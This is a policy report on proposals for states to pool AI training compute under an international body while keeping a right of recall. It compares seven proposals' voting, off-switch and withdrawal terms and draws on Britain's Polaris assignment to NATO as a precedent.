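# Placing a state's AI training compute under an international body with a national right of recall

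## What does it mean to assign compute to an international body and keep a right of recall?

A state assigns compute to an international body when it lets that body decide what some of the state's AI computers work on. If the state also keeps a right of recall, it can take the computers back in a national emergency and remain a member. No such arrangement for AI appears to be in operation, but several groups have proposed that states pool their computers or models. There is a military precedent in Britain, which assigns its nuclear missiles to NATO but keeps the right to use them alone.

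### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of one common model, the H100 from the American company Nvidia. They usually use the method in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. This method divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The conversion measures theoretical speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses it, but notes that memory and software affect a chip's actual performance too.

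A training run produces a model over weeks or months. It starts with billions of arbitrary numbers, which the chips adjust repeatedly as they process the training data, until the model predicts the data well. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Because all the chips adjust the same numbers, they must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Developers therefore build clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips on one site, connected by very fast cables.

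Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to spread across sites than training. A small group of chips can answer each user's question independently, and the groups can sit in different countries. A state that takes back a few thousand scattered chips can therefore run a model it already has, but it needs a large connected cluster to train a new frontier model, one among the most advanced.

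In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies. Their case for pooling starts from the observation that inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, while a training run costs the same however many countries use the model. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they warn that their method has significant limitations. They also think that members could link data centres across borders for some training, with a modest loss of performance compared with a single site.

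### Who has the compute

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest national shares, from October 2026. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report adds that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies on slower ones. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A Hindi-language explainer from ABP Live, an Indian news outlet, puts India at 1.6%.

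Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 as of October 2025. These figures come from a list of known clusters and total about 1.4 million. Estimates of global capacity are much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025. The October 2025 counts are therefore a fair guide to the proportions between countries, but they don't reliably show how many chips any government could obtain.

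They are also old for this industry, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages show new capacity doubling every nine months. By July 2026, about sixty of the largest sites, running or under construction, totalled about 12 million H100 equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, puts that at 27% of the world's deployed compute, which would imply a total of around 44 million. This total is rough because the 12 million includes unfinished sites.

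China's stock is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in the cluster data as lower bounds. In April 2026, ChinaTalk used two separate methods to estimate the stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but was confident only to within an order of magnitude. Part of the uncertainty comes from smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. If each member of a pool had to contribute a fixed share of its national stock, the members would first have to agree on the size of each stock.

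### What a state gives up

A state that puts machines into a pool might hand over any of four things:

- **Ownership** is legal title to the machines.
- **Custody** is physical possession of the machines and of the keys needed to operate them.
- **Direction of use** is the power to decide which jobs the machines run.
- **The right to the results** covers who may hold, run or license the models that come out.

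Commercial leases already separate ownership of chips from control over their use. Epoch AI's list of clusters describes a plan for a very large site at Abilene, Texas, under which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. OpenAI would then direct chips it didn't own. A machine's location is also a poor guide to who benefits from it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own national rankings. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute in other countries, most of it in Johor, Malaysia, and that these rented clusters make up a third of the compute on which they could train their most advanced models.

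But a tenant's position is weak. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern. An international body that only directed its members' chips would be in roughly the same position as Tencent.

Assignment may well transfer only the right to decide how the compute is used. The state would keep legal title to the machines, leave them in a national data centre under national staff, and bargain separately over the models. A small working example is the collaboration between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only updates to a shared model. Abecassis and colleagues cite it as evidence that national centres can join a common training effort while keeping full control of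 their own infrastructure, though it is a research project and a long way from a frontier training run.

Under the same proposal, the founding members would decide what to do with the resulting models. They might license them, have a central entity run them for everyone, or release them openly. Members' rights could grow with their contributions, as at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. If a central entity holds the only copy of the weights, a state that recalls its chips gets back the hardware but not the model.

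Governments don't own most compute, so they can't simply assign it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The total for China in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips sold to companies based there, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as government ownership. Some governments have public machines, such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips. A government that promised any other compute would first have to buy, lease or requisition it.

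It might also need permission from a supplier state, meaning one whose law controls the export or use of chips or models. For advanced chips, that is mainly the United States. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, as ChinaTalk explains. A pool that served Chinese companies would run into that rule well before any state tried to recall its compute.

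### Recall, withdrawal, veto and off-switch

A state that recalls its compute takes back the use of its machines but stays in the agreement. It must still keep its promises to the other members, including any limit on the models it may train. Withdrawing from the treaty ends its membership and, once the withdrawal takes effect, those promises too. Training a model that the agreement forbids is therefore a breach if the state has only recalled its chips, but not if it has properly withdrawn.

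Members exercise votes and vetoes within the body. A veto lets a member stop a training run it dislikes from starting, but the chips stay in the pool, and the veto doesn't let the member use them itself. A vote gives a member less power because the other members can outvote it.

An off-switch lets members or the body stop machines without taking possession of them. Governments can get a similar effect by law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline within days of its launch, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts. The department did not acquire any chips or a copy of the weights. An off-switch can prevent a use that a state fears, but it doesn't provide what recall is meant to provide, which is compute the state can use in an emergency. A host state, where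 the machines are located, can always cut the power, so it has a crude off-switch whatever the treaty provides.

### Why a state might want both halves of the bargain

Money is one reason to pool compute. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no mid-sized economy could keep up a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. How much a group would need is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments as a foundation and think that careful choices can make up for smaller budgets, citing the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came near the frontier at lower cost. Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for the EU to catch up, and treats the idea as a daydream. The disagreement is largely about whether a model somewhat behind the best is good enough.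 It may be for government services, but it is harder to be sure for defence against a rival with the best model.

Pooling compute can also restrain the members. If a state's largest cluster runs jobs that all the members have agreed to, the others have less reason to fear that it is secretly getting ahead. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that most states will accept binding limits on the most dangerous AI only if they get access to the technology in return, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. Shared compute could provide part of that access. But Stauffacher also argues that a state's ambition to train frontier models at home makes it less willing to accept outside constraints, and a right of recall preserves some of that ambition.

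States would want the right anyway, because a government would want computers it could count on in a war where data centres are targets. Attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during the hostilities of June 2026, on the grounds that the computers supported one side's military operations. Stauffacher reports that the outages spread through banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. But recall would be worth little to a state whose share of the pool stood in the country under attack.

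A cyberattack is a different emergency, because the state might need chips within hours, to run defensive models rather than to train new ones. A member might also want its chips back because it lost an argument over how to use them. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership that decides quickly, avoids lengthy consensus-building and gives its appointed leaders operational autonomy. Any body built that way will sometimes use a member's machines for work the member opposes.

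Buying replacement chips would be slow in all these cases. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding limit on compute growth and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A state that has permanently assigned its chips may have no quick way to replace them.

### Five states and one recall

Suppose that five states each assign 100,000 H100-class chips to one body, and that one of them later recalls its share.

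For a mid-sized country, that is a lot of compute. It is more than Abecassis and colleagues found in the known clusters of all the G7 countries outside the United States combined, and about four times the number of chips in Jupiter. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 chips each, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues noted in June 2026 that construction had still not begun, more than a year after the announcement. That much compute is modest by the standards of the leading companies. The Abilene site was already running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025, and Epoch AI counts each of those as about two and a half H100s.

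The five states have agreed that the body directs the chips. They have not yet settled who owns the chips, whose territory they are in, who holds the keys, or who gets the models. A state that recalls its share will get back very different things depending on the answers.

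## Who has proposed pooling national AI compute, and could members take theirs back?

At least seven proposals since 2023 would have states pool AI compute or put it under common control. None gives a member an explicit right to take its compute back in an emergency while remaining a member, though a less prominent draft outside these seven may. Four have no terms for leaving, and two have terms that make it expensive. The seventh is an American-led partnership that allies could leave at any time, but the machines would stay in the United States.

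The exit terms depend largely on each proposal's purpose. Some proposers want one body to do all frontier training so that nobody has to race, and they see a member taking its machines back as a serious threat. Others want to help countries share the cost of a model that few could afford alone, and they worry about partners who stop paying. One group wants frontier training to stop altogether.

### One body for all frontier training

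The earliest of the seven, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It proposed a single high-security facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Member states would ban all other training runs above a limit and make cloud-computing companies enforce it. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per training run.

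Members would mainly give up the right to train such models at home. In return they would share the results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. Most would do little of the work, because the proposal favours wide participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. The paper has no voting rule and no clause on withdrawal or recall. Little can be inferred from that omission, because the paper is a short sketch that sets aside political feasibility and legal detail. But a member would also have trouble identifying its own machines, since the proposal doesn't divide the facility into national shares.

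Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a far more specific proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published it in January as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Forethought proposes nine founding countries. Five already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could apply later, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

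Members would contribute money, goods or services. They would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's approval and oversight. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would therefore mostly be buying a share in new machines, and might never assign the organisation any they already had.

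Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the training limit and don't attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no vote. The United States could therefore decide any ordinary question alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

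How much this would restrain the United States depends on who votes. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision, and nobody could reach two-thirds without the United States. But companies' shares carry no votes, and the organisation would sell the 23% gradually. If only the founders voted at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or about 78%, which is more than two-thirds by itself. The main check would then be the requirement that six founders agree, which is in Forethought's main proposal but not in the draft treaty in its appendix, where two-thirds of the votes is enough.

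Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to off-switches in the data centres. If it proves technically feasible, the organisation would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought wants both measures because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI existed. They are meant to make recall by the strongest member worthless. The United States would physically hold half the machines, but the other founders could turn them off, and it would have only part of the weights. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty, so the negotiators would still have to add them.

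The draft treaty has no recall or withdrawal clause. It is written as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Members could add a right of recall by amending the treaty with two-thirds of the votes, if the United States agreed. Until then, a state that took its machines back would depend on the other members tolerating it. Enforcement is a major decision, and the penalty for outside countries that break the training limit is exclusion from AI-related trade. Members have the right to buy frontier chips, and a state that left might lose that right just when it needed replacements.

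Another 2026 proposal, for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), would centralise more of the machines. States would let the organisation concentrate most frontier compute, for both training and running models, in one or a few monitored sites, starting with existing large training centres. At first, the organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, to which six countries handed control of their coal and steel industries in the early 1950s. Member states would appoint the executive's leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them.

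A large enough minority of members could switch off the machines remotely. The proposal uses 30% of the votes as an illustration, though the final threshold might be above 50%. The low figure is meant to prevent a group of states from shielding a dangerous project, while still being too high for one state to abuse. In the earlier example of five equal members, each has 20% of the votes, so it would take two states to reach 30%. In extreme cases, a state with the means could attack a site, so the sites would be far from population centres.

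Of the seven proposals, this is the only one that plans to return compute to the states. As conditions stabilised, states would regain control over a growing fraction of the compute used to run models. They could use it to run the organisation's models for approved and monitored purposes, with quotas that might reflect each country's population and needs. But the proposal gives a state no way to choose when it gets its compute back, and a state that wanted it in an emergency would be asking when conditions were least stable. A state that defected and kept hardware on its territory would face the off-switches and possibly a missile strike.

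### Partnerships that share the cost

Exit terms are looser in proposals meant mainly to share costs. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading Western AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, published online July 2025). He expected a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

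Allies would commit capital and help order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current generation. Some would also bring other resources, such as parts of the chip supply chain from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, or cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The organisation would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, which has a lead contractor and several tiers of national partners. It would begin with a pilot cluster and one frontier training run, then grow if that went well.

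Belfield considers three ways to count votes: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of them risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore thinks it more likely that the American government would decide and would consult or inform its allies. The allies would still have some influence, because they could raise objections and "could always withdraw participation". To keep them, the project would have to act in ways that most of them could accept.

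An ally that left could stop paying, but it would have no physical control of the chips it had helped to buy, because the clusters would be in the United States, with security run by the American national security community. It might be able to keep the model more easily, since one of Belfield's options is to transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, under monitoring. An ally with a licensed copy and some chips of its own could keep running the model after it left, if the licence allowed it. Belfield also cites Britain's Polaris and Trident missiles as examples of an ally using American systems, but doesn't discuss in that comparison the terms on which Britain may use them.

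Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States or China. Each member could contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and membership could have several levels, from founder to research partner. The partnership would concentrate the work in a few core facilities, so some members would host none. It would try to avoid compute located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, since a foreign provider could cut off access.

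The proposal has no voting rule and no clause on exit or recall, and it deliberately leaves much of the design to the founding members. But recall might be easier in practice than under any of the other proposals, because national computing centres could take part in joint training while keeping full control of their machines. A government with a centre at home could stop contributing. Without an exit or recall clause, though, the partners would have no agreed way to tell a legitimate emergency from a breach. A member whose contribution had gone into a core facility abroad would need the host's cooperation to get anything back.

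In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, two contributors to that proposal, returned to the idea after the American restrictions of June 2026. Anthropic had opened its Claude Mythos 5 model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to European organisations on 2 June. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and the order stood until 1 July. They object that a foreign government could revoke access to Europe's strongest cyber-defence tool at its discretion. A right of recall would create a milder version of the same problem within the partnership, because any member could withdraw compute that the others had come to depend on.

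They suggest that a small group of countries begin by sharing costs, access and key decisions, and expand once common institutions have matured. They don't say how the group would vote or how a member would leave. They report that newer methods are making cross-border training more practical. If these methods work at full scale, more of the pool could stay on its owners' territory, which matters for recall. But nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models, and these methods don't add any chips to the pool.

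*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes a much larger plan in response to the same American restrictions. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go to buying and housing about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is around 7.5 million H100 equivalents at Epoch AI's rate of about two and a half H100s per chip, or fifteen times the combined total assigned by the five states in the earlier example.

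The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome if their relations with Washington got worse. Governments would provide most of the money. Until the new data centres were ready, they would also hand over their public supercomputers, which researchers now use, and the project would rent whatever other compute it could find. A small group of technical founders would run the project like a private AI company, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with it. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access without getting full voting rights, but Leicht gives no voting formula.

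Leicht proposes strict terms for leaving because the United States would have good reason to lure members away one at a time. It might offer a member large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht wants members to commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a defector "cannot simply" take back. Limits on withdrawing equity would further discourage leaving, since a member that left early would lose what it had put in.

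An emergency recall right would weaken that commitment, unless the treaty could distinguish a state under attack from one that had accepted an American offer. Leicht expects some countries to want secure data centres at home for national security exercises. That would give a government physical access to the machines, but not a right to divert them. The plan is also partly a thought experiment. Leicht invites sceptics to read it as proof that the idea is impractical, and doesn't expect governments to find the money.

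### An agreement that removes a leaver's chips

The most detailed withdrawal terms come from people who don't want a joint frontier model at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop states and companies from building AI much more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival. (David Abecassis, who worked on this draft, is not the Adrien Abecassis of the partnership without the United States.)

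Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MAGIC. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep running existing models on their chips. The states would therefore put their compute under common supervision without assigning it to a joint project.

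The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Amendments would need consensus in the council, so each member could veto them. A technical body would handle inspections and adjust the detailed rules, subject to the council's veto. The monitoring system could include a way for the council to disable chips remotely when it couldn't verify what they were doing, and a requirement that a state that broke the agreement give up hardware.

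Article XV lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must help the other members ensure that it can't develop dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

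So a state that withdrew by invoking its supreme interests would lose the compute it might have wanted to protect them. The draft has no separate right of recall. During a cyberattack, the state could still run existing defensive models on its own chips, subject to monitoring. The lack of a recall right would matter more if the state wanted to train a new model above the limit. Scher and colleagues intend to prevent such training, because one state's exit could start a race among the rest.

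They acknowledge that their terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties, and that it is hard to stop a determined state from leaving. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their draft therefore allows members to take "protective actions" against a state that tries to develop superintelligence, even after it has withdrawn. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members should first try other measures, such as sanctions.

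Other parts of the draft also anticipate withdrawal. The council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave. Transfers of chip-making equipment would face tighter rules than transfers of chips, which usually last only a few years. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add:

- The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's clusters that shut them down permanently.
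- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Important AI infrastructure could stand in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

All of these would hinder a recall as well as a withdrawal. Once a state's chips needed other countries' approval to run, the state could not use them simply by taking them back.

### Why off-switches are more common than recall

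Three of the seven proposals give the body or its members some way to turn machines off, but none gives a member the right to return its share to national use. This is probably because turning off a shared cluster deprives every member of it, while recalling a share takes compute from the other members and gives it to the recalling state. People who want to prevent a race can therefore grant off-switches quite freely, but a right of recall could give one member the head start they are trying to prevent.

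This reason is weaker for partnerships that mainly share costs. A mid-sized country with 100,000 chips would not greatly threaten partners who were all well behind the United States. The partnership without the United States could probably accept a recall clause without changing its basic design. Leicht's plan would need a narrow exception to its rule against taking contributions back. In Belfield's partnership, the American government would have to promise to release machines on its own territory, and that promise would be only as reliable as its relationship with the country recalling them.

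Some members would have leverage even if they had no right over the pool. Forethought, Belfield and Leicht point out that American AI depends on suppliers in allied countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The allies could threaten to withhold equipment or materials if the United States shut them out. Leicht would use the threat to keep American chips flowing to the project. But withholding supplies would take effect slowly and damage the allies' own companies. The threat might help a country negotiate access to compute, but it couldn't provide that compute during an attack.

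The table sets out the terms of each proposal in order of date.

| Proposal | What members hand over | Who decides | Who can stop the machines | Recall or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The right to train advanced models elsewhere | No voting rule | No off-switch for members | No clause on either |
| Allied partnership, 2024 (Belfield) | Money, advance chip orders and other resources | The US government, after informing or consulting allies | The United States, as host | Members may leave, but the clusters are in the United States |
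| Partnership without the US or China, November 2025 (Abecassis and colleagues) | Money, compute, data or researchers | Appointed leaders under member oversight; no voting rule | National centres, where they keep control of their machines | No clause on either |
| Draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | The right to train above 10²⁴ FLOP; larger chip clusters go under monitoring | Executive Council, at first the US and China; consensus for amendments | The council, if it cannot verify compliance | No recall; 12 months' notice to leave, and the leaver's chips go abroad or become inoperable |
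| Intelsat for AGI, January 2026 (Forethought) | Money, goods or services; the right to train above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Votes by equity, with 52% for the US; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders | Leaders of all founding members | No clause on either in the draft treaty |
| IOCCR, 2026 | Most frontier compute | A strong executive, with checks by member states and a parliament | A minority of members, for example 30% | No exit procedure; some compute returns as conditions stabilise |
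| The Moonshot, June 2026 (Leicht) | Most of about $500 billion, plus public supercomputers | Technical founders, with a czar from each government; no voting formula | Not specified | No recall; early leavers lose their contribution |

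## How did Britain assign its nuclear missiles to NATO and keep the right to use them alone?

In December 1962 Britain promised to use its new nuclear missiles for the defence of the Western Alliance, except where the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. It needed no one's permission to invoke this exception, and British crews would hold the missiles on British submarines. The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years, but no British government is known to have invoked the exception, so it is unknown how its allies would react to a real recall.

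### The bargain at Nassau

The arrangement followed the cancellation of Skybolt, an American ballistic missile launched from aircraft. Britain relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons and had planned to use Skybolt to keep those bombers useful for longer. At a meeting in Nassau in the Bahamas, President Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that Skybolt was late and over budget and that the United States had other weapons it could use instead.

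Kennedy and Macmillan discussed three missiles, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*. Kennedy offered to pay half the remaining cost of developing Skybolt, but Macmillan doubted that it would succeed. Kennedy then suggested Hound Dog, another air-launched missile, which Macmillan turned down for technical reasons. They settled on Polaris, a missile launched from submarines.

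American officials did not want to sell Polaris without conditions, because American policy was to discourage national nuclear forces and Kennedy feared that other allies would ask for the same help. On 10 December the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had raised the idea of giving Britain a more modern weapon if the venture became multilateral, according to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962).

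Under paragraph 6 of the agreement, the two countries could start by assigning NATO some of their existing bombers and other nuclear forces, which NATO would target under its own plans. Under paragraph 8, the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the warheads and submarines. Britain would then assign the new force to NATO on the same terms as the bombers. Both countries would also make forces available for a future multilateral NATO fleet.

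The exception comes at the end of that paragraph, or in paragraph 9 of the version in CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962). Macmillan "made it clear" that Britain would use the force for the alliance in all circumstances except where its government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

Macmillan had to fight for those words. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records that in the talks of 19 December, Kennedy accepted that a country could withdraw its weapons in an extreme case, but George Ball, the under secretary of state, said that the American plan had mixed crews and no right of withdrawal. Later in the meeting, Macmillan offered to assign all of Britain's Polaris force to NATO if the Queen kept the "right to draw back" in an emergency like that of 1940, when British troops in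 France were under a French general until Churchill had to order their commander to make for the Channel ports to save them.

At a later session Macmillan conceded that "dire emergency" would be hard to define, because someone would have to say how dire it had to be. As examples he gave the Soviet Union's rocket threats during the Suez crisis and Iraq's threat to Kuwait. Kennedy said he assumed Britain didn't mean to use nuclear weapons against Iraq's leader. Macmillan rejected an American draft and insisted on the words "supreme national interest", according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session. He said he would rather have no agreement than accept the American wording. The final text doesn't define an emergency and leaves the decision to the British government.

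### What the exception leaves open

Britain's right to use the missiles alone is a very clear example of a self-judging clause, because Britain itself decided when it applied. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, told Parliament in January 1963 that Britain had "an absolute right" to use the weapons for any purpose if it decided that supreme national interests were at stake, and that this decision was for the British government alone (Hansard, 1963). In other circumstances the missiles would be under NATO's political control.

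Neither government defined a supreme national interest. When a member of Parliament asked Macmillan to name one that might justify using the weapons, he replied that a country's government must hold the right to use any of its arms, according to Hansard (1963). He may have had good reason not to answer, since an enemy could learn from a published list which British interests it could safely threaten.

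The agreement has no notice period, no review by the allies, no penalty for invoking the exception wrongly, and no procedure for returning the force to NATO afterwards. Britain could invoke the exception and remain in both NATO and the Polaris programme. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by contrast, a state that invokes its supreme interests has to withdraw from it and lose its chips.

Britain and the United States already had an understanding that neither would use nuclear weapons without consulting the other, "if circumstances permit". Outside the text, Macmillan assured Kennedy that a British government would give the same notice before acting under the exception. Members of Parliament laughed when he told them about the qualification, and he replied that a country might have only a few minutes before it had to shoot back (Hansard).

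The Nassau text was a joint statement by two leaders, but the missile contract gave it more legal weight. Article I of the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) makes the sale subject to the understandings about British submarines reached at Nassau, including both the promise to assign the force and the exception to it. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983) records that the two governments agreed in 1982 to read every reference to Polaris in the agreement as including Trident II, the missile Britain uses now. The exception therefore carried over to the new missile without the governments having to renegotiate its wording.

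### Why Britain could have used it

Britain could take its nuclear force back without anyone else having to hand it over. Macmillan told Parliament that the missiles would be British property from the time of purchase. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and British crews would take their orders from British ministers. In February 1963 he also ruled out any foreign lock on the warheads and promised that the Admiralty would always have its own communications with the submarines, according to Hansard (1963).

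*Labour policy and the nuclear inheritance*, a chapter of Matthew Jones's official history of the British deterrent, describes a planned national communications system through which the government could order the use of its main nuclear weapons and stop them "being fired on the orders of any other authority". To recall the force, the government would send a message to a submarine whose crew already answered to London.

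The United States supplied much of the rest. The sales agreement covers the missiles and the equipment for guidance, launching, fire control and navigation, along with spare parts, technical documents, training and the use of American test ranges. Britain could fire the missiles it already had without continuing American help, but keeping the force working for decades would have been much harder.

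### How independent was the force?

Macmillan described the agreement differently to different audiences. In public he was confident that it safeguarded British independence. At Nassau, Kennedy asked what he would say if people asked whether Britain still had an independent deterrent. Macmillan answered that Britain was making "an independent British contribution" to the West's nuclear defence, and Kennedy noted that the stress fell on "contribution". In the same conversation Macmillan called the whole thing "ridiculous", since a few British submarines would add little to an arsenal that could already blow up the world. He wanted them partly for status and influence. George Brown, for the Labour opposition, proposed a motion calling the independent deterrent an illusion.

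Officials later distinguished between firing the missiles and maintaining them. A British defence memo transcribed by Stewart (2024) in *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* records concern that Britain was becoming more dependent on the United States for "non-operational aspects" of its programme. According to the memo, the American obligations under the sales agreement were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, but there was no guarantee that the United States would keep helping if it thought its interests were being harmed. Either country could also end a separate 1958 agreement on nuclear co-operation with a year's notice. The United States had reduced its help before, withdrawing support on all but basic technology while Britain suspended nuclear testing between 1963 and 1971.

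Historians and analysts still disagree about whether Britain could use the missiles alone in practice. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, calls it controversial whether Britain could launch without American targeting information, or would be willing to launch against American opposition. Ownership has also become less clear. Macmillan had promised that the Polaris missiles would be British property, but the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes the Trident II missiles as leased from the United States.

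Britain controlled the boats, crews and warheads, so it could probably have used the force alone in a crisis. But it could not have counted on keeping the force in service for decades after a serious break with its supplier. A state that recalls its compute may similarly depend on its chip supplier over the long term.

A more recent British purchase lacks even the short-term independence that Britain has with its missiles. Jinks explains in *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* that in June 2025 the government announced it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft to carry American nuclear bombs, and would assign the aircraft to NATO. Britain could take back the aircraft, but the bombs would still be American.

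### The command a state keeps

NATO can direct forces it doesn't own because its members delegate part of their authority over them. A state keeps what NATO calls full command, which covers everything from discipline and supply to the final say over where its troops serve. It delegates only operational command or operational control, which let a NATO commander give the forces missions and move them for agreed purposes. In this report's terms, the state delegates direction of use and keeps ownership and custody.

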